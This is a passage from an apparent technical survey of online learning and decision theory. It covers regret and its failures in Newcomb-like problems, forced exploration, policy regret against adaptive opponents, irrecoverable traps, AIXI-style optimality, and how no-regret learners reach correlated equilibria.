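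Under the bidder criterion, a bidder that recommends a₀ and promises ½ always keeps its promise, so the learner must average at least ½, as with any sure reward. This requires taking a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A bidder that recommends a₁ and promises 1 loses 1 from its record at every test. The reward a₁ would have given in the other rounds doesn't affect the calculation, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave it undefined.

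### When the lowest regret brings the lowest reward

The T/4 bound does not apply to a learner that can randomize. Suppose that a separate run of its program, with its own coin tosses, determines what a₁ pays. If the learner takes each option half the time, both pay ½ on average, and its expected regret is zero. Taking a₀ three-quarters of the time would raise its average earnings from 0.5 to 0.56 per round, but it would also raise its expected regret to 0.19 per round.

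The conflict can be much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an example from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

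In their version, p is the probability that the learner takes a₁, which corresponds to taking one box. Option a₁ pays ¼ + p/2, and option a₂ pays p/4 more than that. The learner's expected reward is

p(¼ + p/2) + (1 − p)(¼ + 3p/4) = ¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

Since a₂ is never worse than a₁, regret is the value of a₂ minus this reward, which comes to p²/4.

| p | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ | Expected reward | Regret |
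|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p, so both are highest for a learner that always takes a₁ and lowest for one that always takes a₂. A Hannan-consistent learner must therefore bring its average p² down to zero, which lowers its reward from as much as ¾ to ¼. At every step a₂ looks better, so the learner shifts toward it, which lowers the value of both options.

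If we change the example so that a₂ pays the same as a₁, every learner has zero regret, so regret doesn't distinguish a learner that earns ¾ from one that earns ¼.

For a deterministic learner, p is either 0 or 1 in each round, so a₁ gives a reward of ¾ whenever the learner takes it. A bidder that recommends a₁ and promises ¾ always keeps its promise, so the learner has to average at least ¾.

Not everyone agrees with this answer. According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should judge an action by what it would cause, and treat anything the agent can no longer affect as fixed. The prediction has already been made when the learner acts, so a₂ yields p/4 more whatever p is. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that in Newcomb's problem almost all those who take one box get $1 million and most of those who take both get $1,000, but he still holds that taking both is rational, because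 it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, regret measures the right thing, and the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

Under the rival *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges each action by the reward it expects given that it takes that action, and so takes one box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their criterion generally agrees with this theory in such cases. They acknowledge the controversy, but think a criterion for learners shouldn't require the policy with the lowest reward merely because that policy also lowers the value of the actions not taken.

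### Can an agent always toss a coin?

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which causal reasoning leads an agent to make a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that the buyer was predicted not to take, and these predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average. A causal decision theorist buys one anyway. At most one box is empty, so the buyer must think that at least one of them has a 50% or higher chance of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50.

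The seller doesn't need to be a good predictor. With 55% accuracy, the seller could put in $2.10 instead of $3. A purchase would then return about 95 cents on average, but a buyer who reasons causally would still value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

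A buyer does much better with a coin that the seller can't predict. If the seller fills one box and the buyer tosses the coin to choose between the two, the chosen box contains $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents. The standard defence of regret also relies on random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that computer programs can nearly always make such choices. To predict a program designed to be unpredictable, an opponent would need its source code, the exact state of the machine, and the exact inputs from sources such as video streams or a hardware random number generator.

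They still don't want a theory of choice to depend on this. Such a theory should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face, and an agent could lack an independent source of randomness. They find it odd that a theory of learning should hold only because such situations are currently rare.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an opponent can punish randomizing. The seller may be unable to predict how a coin will land, but the decision to toss it is no harder to predict than any other, and the seller can leave both boxes empty if a toss seems likely. Low regret does not generally protect against such an opponent, because a penalty that lowers every action's payoff equally leaves regret unchanged.

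The appeal to generality is the weaker of the two objections, because a theory can be useful even if it covers only agents that can randomize. The Newcomb-like example is more serious because minimizing regret produces the lowest reward even when the learner has perfect random numbers.

Avoiding randomization also has a drawback. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a traveler can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the traveler. Bell and colleagues assume that Death knows the traveler's probabilities but not the result of a random draw. A traveler who follows any deterministic rule then dies every time, while one who tosses a coin survives half the time. A deterministic learner could die in every round and still meet the bidder criterion, since no bidder that recommends a particular city can keep a promise above zero. The criterion requires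 the learner to do better only if "toss a coin" is one of the options. A bidder can then recommend the toss and promise 0.49, and the learner has to survive about half the time.

### Beliefs that never lose money

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why a learner can't simply use the prices of a logical inductor to estimate each action's reward, assuming it takes that action, and then take the action with the highest estimate. They attribute the failure to a problem that Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017.

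Suppose that every day the learner can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its estimate for the $10 bill comes from *conditional bets*, which are void unless the learner takes that bill. One trader, who has most of the money in the market, bets that the $5 bill is worth $5 and that taking the $10 bill would yield nothing. Each day then goes as follows:

1. The other traders have too little money to move the prices much, so the learner's estimates are about $5 for the $5 bill and about $0 for the $10 bill.
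2. The learner takes the $5 bill.
3. The rich trader's bets about the $5 bill were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its bets about the $10 bill are void, so it loses nothing on those either.
4. The trader starts the next day as rich as before and makes the same bets.

Other traders may know that the $10 bill is worth $10, but their bets on it are void too, so they never earn the money needed to correct the price. Garrabrant showed that there is a logical inductor for which this goes on forever. It still meets the criterion, because nobody can exploit a wrong price for something that never happens. With bidders, the mistake can't last. If a bidder recommends the $10 bill and promises its full value, that is more than the learner expects, so the learner has to test the bidder, and the test succeeds.

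Making the inductor's prices consistent with everything already proved would help in this example, because it is easy to prove what each bill is worth. But a learner needs estimates mainly for actions whose rewards it can't work out by proof.

Proofs can also mislead an agent about its own actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that takes a $10 bill unless it finds a proof that taking a $5 bill would pay more. If the program found a proof of the claim "if the program takes the $5 bill it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 bill it gets $0", it would take the $5 bill, and the claim would then be true. The first half would be correct, and the second half would be an if-statement about an action the program doesn't take, which formal logic counts as true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of some claim would make the claim true, then one can prove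 the claim itself. The claim about the bills is therefore provable, and a program that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5 bill.

The agent may not benefit from being slightly uncertain about its own behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would do so only when malfunctioning. If it turns left for this reason, it has learned nothing about what lies to the right.

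Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns choices that an agent would have wanted to make before it learned something. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice pays p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her payment to zero. But if she shows every low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she pays $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs her 50 cents per game on average, while never showing a card costs 25 cents.

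An agent that decides after seeing its card will show the card if it is low. Under *updateless decision theory*, the agent does whatever would have seemed wisest beforehand, so Alice hides her card. A Bayesian can do this by going back to the probabilities it held before the draw. A logical inductor can't do the same when the secret is the result of a calculation that Alice has finished and Bob hasn't, because its earlier prices don't form a prior over all the possible results. Garrabrant knew of no substitute.

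### Forced exploration and its costs

The usual remedy for untested beliefs is *forced exploration*, in which the learner takes every action with at least some small probability ε. Some of the conditional bets then take effect, and traders who are wrong about the $10 bill lose money. The learner eventually takes the $10 bill in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the learner must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the others.

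Designers of *decision markets*, in which an organization uses experts' forecasts to choose an action, use the same remedy. Suppose a company launches whichever of two products an expert rates more likely to succeed, and fines the expert the squared error of the forecast for that product. The expert knows that the first product has a 50% chance of success and the second 10%. If the expert forecasts honestly, the company launches the first product and the expected fine is 0.25. If the expert instead lowers the forecast for the first product to 5%, the company launches the second and the expected fine falls to 0.09. Nobody finds out that the forecast for the first product was false, because that product is never launched.

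The company can remove this incentive by giving each product some chance of being launched and weighting the scores from unlikely launches more heavily, much as Exp3 does with rewards. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters needn't know these chances, as long as they trust that none is zero. But the company must then sometimes launch the product it expects to fail. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, point out that very small chances make the experts' rewards highly variable and expose the company to large worst-case losses. They propose scoring the forecasts against independent evidence about the products. This lets the company always launch the product that looks best, but only if it already has such evidence.

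Some trials are also dangerous. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, simulated a choice between two slot machines. In "risky" worlds, the machine that paid out more often could also make the player lose 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky and two Bayesian agents knew this, the one that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 7.5% for the one that explored at random. The paper's own agent, which judges each choice by the worst of several models, an approach related to Kosoy's incomplete models, also had a rate of 4%, without being told how common risky worlds were. When 99% of worlds were safe, its caution led to a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent that didn't explore.

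Even harmless exploration can mislead a learner, because it shows only what happens when the learner takes an action unexpectedly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a rare, random theft, so a guard who explored this way could find stealing very profitable, even though the interviewer would never hire someone whose policy was to steal.

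Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for learners that estimate the value of each action from experience, never stop trying every action, and choose the action with the highest estimate with a probability that approaches 1. If such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each action it takes is the best one available given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so only the policy of always taking both is ratifiable. A learner that isn't forced to explore can keep earning 10 because it never discovers that taking the second box as well would earn more under its current policy.

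Testing bidders can lead to the same result. In the example with a₁ and a₂, suppose the payoffs depend on a forecast f, made from the learner's past record, instead of on its actual choice. Then a₁ yields ¼ + f/2, and a₂ yields f/4 more. If an efficient program can compute f, the class includes a bidder that recommends a₂ and promises exactly the reward a₂ will yield. The learner can't keep rejecting this bidder, so it has to match those promises on average. As long as the forecasts follow its record, it can do so only by taking a₂ nearly always, and its reward falls to ¼. The bidder criterion ignores effects on later rounds, so it favors a₁ only if the payoff responds to the choice the learner makes in that round.

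The environment may also detect exploration and punish it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses a troll who guards a bridge and punishes only those who cross in order to explore. A learner that initially believes crossing is good keeps crossing safely, and its belief grows stronger. A learner that is initially pessimistic crosses only when it explores, gets punished each time, and never learns that it could cross safely.

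Another approach is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. This is the best policy, because always taking one box earns $10 times the accuracy on average, and at 55% that equals the $5.50 earned by always taking both. But they gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to learn from experience how its own predictability affects its rewards.

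## Actions with lasting consequences

In each round of the *repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The learner's opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and afterward copying the learner's previous move.

Regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting yields a reward at least 0.2 higher than cooperating, so the learner's regret against "always defect" grows by at least 0.2 every time it cooperates. A Hannan-consistent learner must therefore defect in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Tit-for-tat then defects as well, and the learner's average reward falls to 0.2, although it would have averaged 0.6 by always cooperating.

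The bidder criterion leads to the same result, much as it did when payoffs depended on a forecast made from the learner's past record. A bidder that recommends defecting can always promise the exact reward for defecting, and the learner can match those promises on average only by nearly always defecting. Both conditions depend on a move's reward in the same round but not on its effect on the next one.

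### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts, because it compares the learner's earnings with what a rival would earn if the opponent kept reacting to the learner's moves instead of the rival's. They propose comparing the learner with a rival that had acted from the start, with the opponent reacting to the rival's moves.

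Write rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the reward in round t, which may depend on every action so far. If the learner plays x₁, x₂ and so on, its ordinary regret against a rival that always plays y is the sum over all rounds of

rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

Its *policy regret* is the sum of

rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

In both cases, y is the action that makes the sum largest. The two definitions agree if the opponent ignores the learner's past moves, but they differ greatly against tit-for-tat over 1,000 rounds.

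| Learner | Reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | 500.6 | 100.2 | 99.4 |
| Always cooperates | 600 | 400 | 0 |

A learner can lower its ordinary regret by reducing the rewards counted for its rivals. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that responds to a certain action by making every action worthless in the next round. A learner that keeps playing that action earns nothing, but its regret stops growing because the usual calculation counts its rivals' rewards as zero too.

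### Opponents with short memories

A learner can keep its policy regret small if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m moves. For tit-for-tat, m is 1, as it is for an environment that charges a fee for switching actions.

Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of equal length. The learner plays one action throughout a block, then passes the block's average reward to an ordinary algorithm such as Exp3, which treats the block as a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so it behaves as it would toward a learner that had always played that action.

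With blocks of τ rounds, and an algorithm whose regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which covers the rounds when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. But they leave the algorithm fewer blocks to learn from, so the first term grows. For Exp3 with two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of about 74 rounds give the smallest bound, about 40,400 points, or 0.04 per round. In general, the bound grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret.

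Against tit-for-tat, a block of 74 rounds of cooperation gives an average payoff of at least 0.591 per round, even if the learner defected just before it. A block of defection of the same length gives at most 0.211. The algorithm learns to cooperate from these averages.

*Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2006) uses a similar idea with blocks that get longer. The learner records the average reward it has earned while following each expert. It usually follows the expert with the best average, but sometimes picks one at random. Each time it returns to an expert, it follows that expert for longer, so the environment has time to settle into its response. The experts can be complete strategies for the game, including tit-for-tat.

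According to *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, this method is asymptotically optimal for a finite class of experts, though with no stated speed of convergence. The paper extends the method to a class containing every program. Arora and colleagues note that de Farias and Megiddo's analysis assumes the learner can discover an action's true value at any point in the game by repeating the action long enough.

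This assumption fails against an opponent that cooperates until the learner first defects and then defects forever. A learner that defects even once can never again earn 0.6 per round, so it can no longer find out what steady cooperation would have earned.

A learner can also fail by persisting with one choice. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) considers a player, Alice, who chooses among experts. If she eventually settles on one expert for good, she may miss a better one. If she always switches eventually, her opponent can predict with high confidence when she will switch, and can reveal an expert's long-term payoff only to a player who follows that expert for longer.

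### Traps

No learner can keep its policy regret small against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first action. Suppose the learner starts with some action y with probability p. The opponent makes all later rewards 0 if the first action was y, and 1 if it was anything else. The learner's policy regret grows by p per round, while its ordinary regret is zero because its actions after the first round don't affect its rewards.

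This opponent has to know the learner's program, but a class of two fixed environments causes the same problem. In the first, going left at the start leads to a reward of 1 in every round, and going right leads to 0 in every round. In the second, the rewards are swapped. A learner that goes left with probability p expects to earn pT points over T rounds in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. The best policy for each environment earns T. The learner therefore expects to fall short by at least T/2 in one of them, or 500 points in 1,000 rounds.

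The wrong action here is a *trap*, a mistake from which the learner can't recover. After one round the learner knows exactly which environment it is in, but by then the information is useless. Earlier guarantees relied on the learner making mistakes and correcting them. In the auction, for example, every bidder can fail many times. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that, without further assumptions, traps make it impossible to guarantee low regret even for a finite class of environments.

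Bayesian decision theory still gives an answer. An agent that considers the first environment 90% likely goes left and expects 0.9 per round. As *computational complexity of rl with traps* points out, this standard remains well defined when low regret is unattainable. But the choice now depends entirely on the prior, and the agent cannot recover if the prior was bad.

### Optimality in all computable environments

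AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, applies this Bayesian approach to every computable environment. It weights environments much as Solomonoff's predictor weights programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Later rewards count for less, according to a fixed *discounting* schedule.

For prediction, the choice of programming language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that nothing similar holds for AIXI. For any computable policy, a prior can give 99% of its weight to the hypothesis that everything goes as the agent would otherwise expect while it follows the policy, but that the reward is 0 forever after the first deviation. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, so the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that.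 While the agent follows the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the rest of its beliefs, so no observation can count against it.

For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only a third of the bits right. If the agent cares about future rewards, it can keep getting a third right forever, although tossing a coin would get half right. Similarly, the trader was never proved wrong about the $10 bill because the learner never took it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a partial remedy called *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent occasionally draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

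The simplest no-outperformance condition is *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. It doesn't depend on a prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy outperforms the learner's. At some point the two must choose different actions. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives reward 1 forever after the learner's action and 0 forever after the other. The other policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Even a policy of doing nothing is therefore Pareto optimal.

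*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two criteria that require good behavior only in the long run. Both use the gap, at each step, between the discounted reward the learner will get from then on and the most it could still get. *Strong asymptotic optimality* requires this gap to go to zero in every environment in the class. *Weak asymptotic optimality* requires only the gap's average over time to go to zero, so serious mistakes may continue forever if they become rare enough.

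No deterministic learner can be strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable. In one environment, "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0, so a strongly optimal learner must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical until that time, but afterward, once the learner has made a long enough run of "down", every further "down" pays 1. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, the proof uses a run of about 29 steps. Starting that run is worth about 0.75, but the learner never completes it and so earns at most ½.

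No deterministic program can achieve even weak optimality, because an environment can run the program and reward only the action the program doesn't choose. With discounting at a constant rate, a weakly optimal learner exists, but no program can compute its choices. At step k, it starts a burst of random exploration with probability 1/k and continues for about log k steps. The bursts must keep getting longer to find rewards that require a long series of actions. Lattimore and Hutter also give a discounting schedule for which no weakly optimal policy exists. Under this schedule, half of the remaining value at step t lies beyond step 2t, so an adequate test can take as long as the learner has already been running.

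Random choice helps here too. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a learner that is strongly optimal with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The learner is more likely to explore when it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty.

These standards have a serious loophole, because a learner stuck with a reward of 0 forever counts as optimal once no policy can do better. In the example with two environments, going left and going right are both asymptotically optimal in both environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) can therefore prove its result for finite classes of arbitrary environments, even though no learner avoids the trap in both environments of the example. Leike and Hutter add that the known weakly optimal learner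 has to explore even when it considers an action very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good standard would be.

### Classes in which the learner can recover

Learning becomes possible again if the class contains only environments that allow recovery from mistakes. One example is an opponent with a short memory, which forgets any mistake within m rounds. Another is the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Roughly, the process is ergodic if the learner can always get back to every state. According to Leike and Hutter, a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if it looks further ahead over time.

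The other common assumption is that learning happens in *episodes* and that the environment returns to its starting state after each one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* points out that most guarantees for learners of this kind assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Its learner can ask an adviser for help, which leads to a regret bound for a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, even if they contain traps. In the example with two environments, asking one question in the first round would be enough.

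*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to infinitely many states, while the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It measures regret against the mentor who answers the questions, so a poor mentor sets a low standard. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that the class must still be restricted, because in general a learner must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class, the total chance of catastrophe can go to zero while questions become rare. This is stronger than an ordinary regret bound, which would only make the average chance per round go to zero and could still leave catastrophe nearly certain over all rounds.

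### Environments that are only partly specified

It is also unrealistic to assume that some hypothesis in the class describes the environment completely. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) replaces complete descriptions with incomplete models, like those in Kosoy's theory of forecasting. For each action, a model gives a set of probability distributions over what the learner may observe. The observation may come from any distribution in the set, and which one can depend on the learner's past behavior. One of its examples is a household robot that can predict how objects will move but can't assign definite probabilities to what people will do.

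The learner's reward is compared with what a true model guarantees. If, under a model, one slot machine pays at least 0.7 on average and another at least 0.4, the model's guarantee is 0.7 per round. If several models are true, the learner must do about as well as the highest of their guarantees. Reliable promises play the same role in the bidder criterion.

To allow for delayed effects, we can treat a whole episode as one round and a policy for the episode as one action. Suppose each episode is ten games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat opponent that restarts each episode. The best policy cooperates nine times and then defects, scoring 6.4 points. If the class includes a model of this opponent, the learner must approach 6.4 points per episode. If the class contains only a model in which the opponent may do anything, the guarantee is just 2 points per episode, and always defecting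 meets it.

Appel and Kosoy prove that a learner can keep its regret over T episodes from growing faster than H√(S³AT), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This ignores logarithmic factors and assumes a suitable limit on the rewards in an episode. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on regret per episode shrinks by a factor of about 10, compared with about 4.6 for the earlier bound.

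The learner gets its forecasts from a simulated prediction market. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the forecasts conflict with it. The market keeps the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. One more bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. Without this bettor, the market could keep forecasting 0.9 for a machine that pays 0.8, since 0.9 is consistent with a true model in which the machine pays at least 0.7. The learner then chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that balance the reward it might lose against what it would learn about which models are false.

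Appel and Kosoy also give a test for whether a class is learnable, meaning that some learner's regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. The test is based on how much reward per round the learner could lose to models that differ from its forecasts by only about ε. The class is learnable if this loss shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the forecasting errors grow slowly enough. It is not learnable if the loss shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. Their algorithm for episodes isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √T. Because the state resets after each episode, the result doesn't cover permanent traps.

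### Auctions over long plans

A bidder in the single-round auction receives only that round's reward, so it has no reason to pay for an action that brings rewards later. Even if it could collect later rewards, it would have to win an auction at every step of its plan, and another bidder could ruin the plan by bidding slightly more for one essential step.

An obvious solution is to auction whole plans. The winner pays once, controls all the actions in the plan, and collects the rewards when they arrive. But then we have to decide what happens if, while the plan is under way, someone else offers more than the winner paid.

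If the owner may refuse to sell, a bidder that is rich at the start can buy control over a very long period for much less than it is worth, because nobody else can afford to compete. The steady income from its plan keeps it rich enough to win again, so bidders with better plans never get control.

If the owner of a plan must sell it to any higher bidder, rivals can wait to see how the plan will turn out before they bid. Suppose a plan starts with an action on day 1 and depends on a fair coin toss on day 2. On day 3 it pays 15 if the coin landed heads and 5 if it landed tails. The plan is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder might pay 10 for it. If the coin lands heads, a rival offers slightly more than 10 and takes over a plan that is now certain to pay 15. If it lands tails, the rival doesn't bid and the owner is left with 5. The owner gets about 7.5 on average for a plan that cost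 10.

Bidding 7.5 doesn't help, because the rival then has to offer only slightly more than 7.5 after heads. If the original price is b, the owner gets about b half the time and 5 the other half, so it breaks even only when b is 5. The learner could then choose another plan that yields a guaranteed 6, although the first plan is worth 10.

The problem disappears if enough bidders compete after the toss, since they will raise the price after heads to 15, and the original owner will receive that amount. The owner could also protect itself by stating in advance that the plan is worth 15 after heads and 5 after tails. But it would then have to track every piece of news that might affect the plan's value, even though the original decision required only the average. A separate prediction market could supply these valuations, but its traders would need an incentive to forecast what matters for the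 decision. And if their forecasts alone determined which plan the learner chose, nobody would test the forecasts about the plans it rejected.

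## Learners playing games against each other

The opponents in the previous section followed fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In this section, every player in a repeated game is a learner that satisfies a no-outperformance condition. The possible long-run outcomes depend on the condition, and game theorists describe them as different kinds of *equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by making a certain kind of change.

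### Three kinds of equilibrium

Ann and Ben play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If they make the same move, both get 0.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players choose independently, possibly at random, and neither can do better by changing strategy if the other doesn't. The only Nash equilibrium of this game is for both to play each move a third of the time. Each then wins a third of the rounds, and the rest are ties.

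In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, one player's move can carry information about the other's. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a referee could pick at random one of the six outcomes that aren't ties and privately tell each player which move to make. If Ben hears "rock", he knows that Ann is equally likely to have heard "paper" or "scissors". If Ann obeys, rock and scissors would each win half the time and paper would never win, so Ben can't win more often by disobeying. When both players obey, each wins half the rounds instead of a third.

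A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player would gain by ignoring the referee and making the same move every time. Suppose the referee still avoids ties and uses all three moves equally often, but lets Ann win 60% of the rounds. Ben wins 40%, which is better than the third he would win by always playing the same move. But when Ben is told to play paper, Ann plays scissors 60% of the time and rock 40%, so he would do better to play rock. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

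Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this game, Ann and Ben win equally often in any correlated equilibrium, each winning between a third and a half of the rounds. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, either player can win anywhere from a third to two thirds of the rounds.

### From small regret to equilibrium

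Learners' history of play can stand in for a referee. After T rounds, imagine a referee who draws one of those rounds at random and tells each player the move they made in it. Ben's regret per round against "always rock" equals what he would gain on average by ignoring this referee and always playing rock. If every player is Hannan consistent, all such gains shrink to zero or below, so the history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only such equilibrium.

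To reach correlated equilibria, the learner needs a stricter comparison. *Swap regret*, which Blum and Mansour study in *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), compares the learner with every rule that replaces some of its moves with others, such as "whenever I played rock, play paper instead". In a textbook chapter, Blum and Mansour give an example from investing: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". If the learner's moves are a₁, a₂ and so on, and rₜ(a) is the reward for move a in round t, swap regret is the sum over all rounds of

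rₜ(φ(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ),

where φ is the replacement rule that makes the sum largest. Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every move with the same one. If Ben loses 60–40 as above, his ordinary regret is about −0.07 per round. His swap regret is 0.2, because he would have won 60% of the rounds by replacing paper with rock, rock with scissors and scissors with paper.

The argument with the imaginary referee works here too. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) proves that the history approaches the set of correlated equilibria exactly when no player's average reward would have been noticeably higher under any rule that replaces one move with another. It also describes a simple procedure, *regret matching*. If Ben's last move was rock, he works out how much higher his average reward would have been if he had played paper every time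 he played rock, and does the same for scissors. He switches to each move with a probability proportional to this difference, or zero if the difference is negative, and plays rock again with the remaining probability. If all players do this, their history approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1.

The history need not settle on any one equilibrium. It either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomizes or leaves the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often, though by smaller and smaller margins. Rock-paper-scissors has no such Nash equilibrium, so in that game the history keeps leaving the set.

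*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) had already shown a different way to reach correlated equilibria. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's next move and plays the best response to them. Whenever Ben plays rock, rock is the best move under his forecast for that round. A move that is best under each of several forecasts is also best under their average, so rock is best under the average of Ben's forecasts in those rounds. Because the forecasts are calibrated, that average matches how often Ann played each move in those rounds, so Ben would not have done better by playing a different move in all of them.

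This argument can fail when moves are tied. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players always forecast a 50% chance of heads. Heads and tails are then equally good, and suppose both players break the tie by alternating in step. Both forecasts are calibrated, but one player loses every round. Foster and Vohra therefore require a fixed rule for breaking ties.

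None of these methods leads specifically to Nash equilibria. The players' moves become correlated because they see the same history, and Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium can result from some calibrated forecasts. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, adds a computational reason: under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, whereas a correlated equilibrium is easy to compute.

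### What small swap regret costs

Blum and Mansour show how to turn any algorithm with small ordinary regret into one with small swap regret:

1. Run a separate copy of the algorithm for each move. The rock copy has the job of finding the best replacement for rock.
2. In each round, every copy recommends a probability for each move. Find probabilities that reproduce themselves, so that drawing a copy with these probabilities and following its recommendation yields each move with the same probabilities again.
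3. Play according to these probabilities, and charge each copy a share of the loss equal to its own move's probability.

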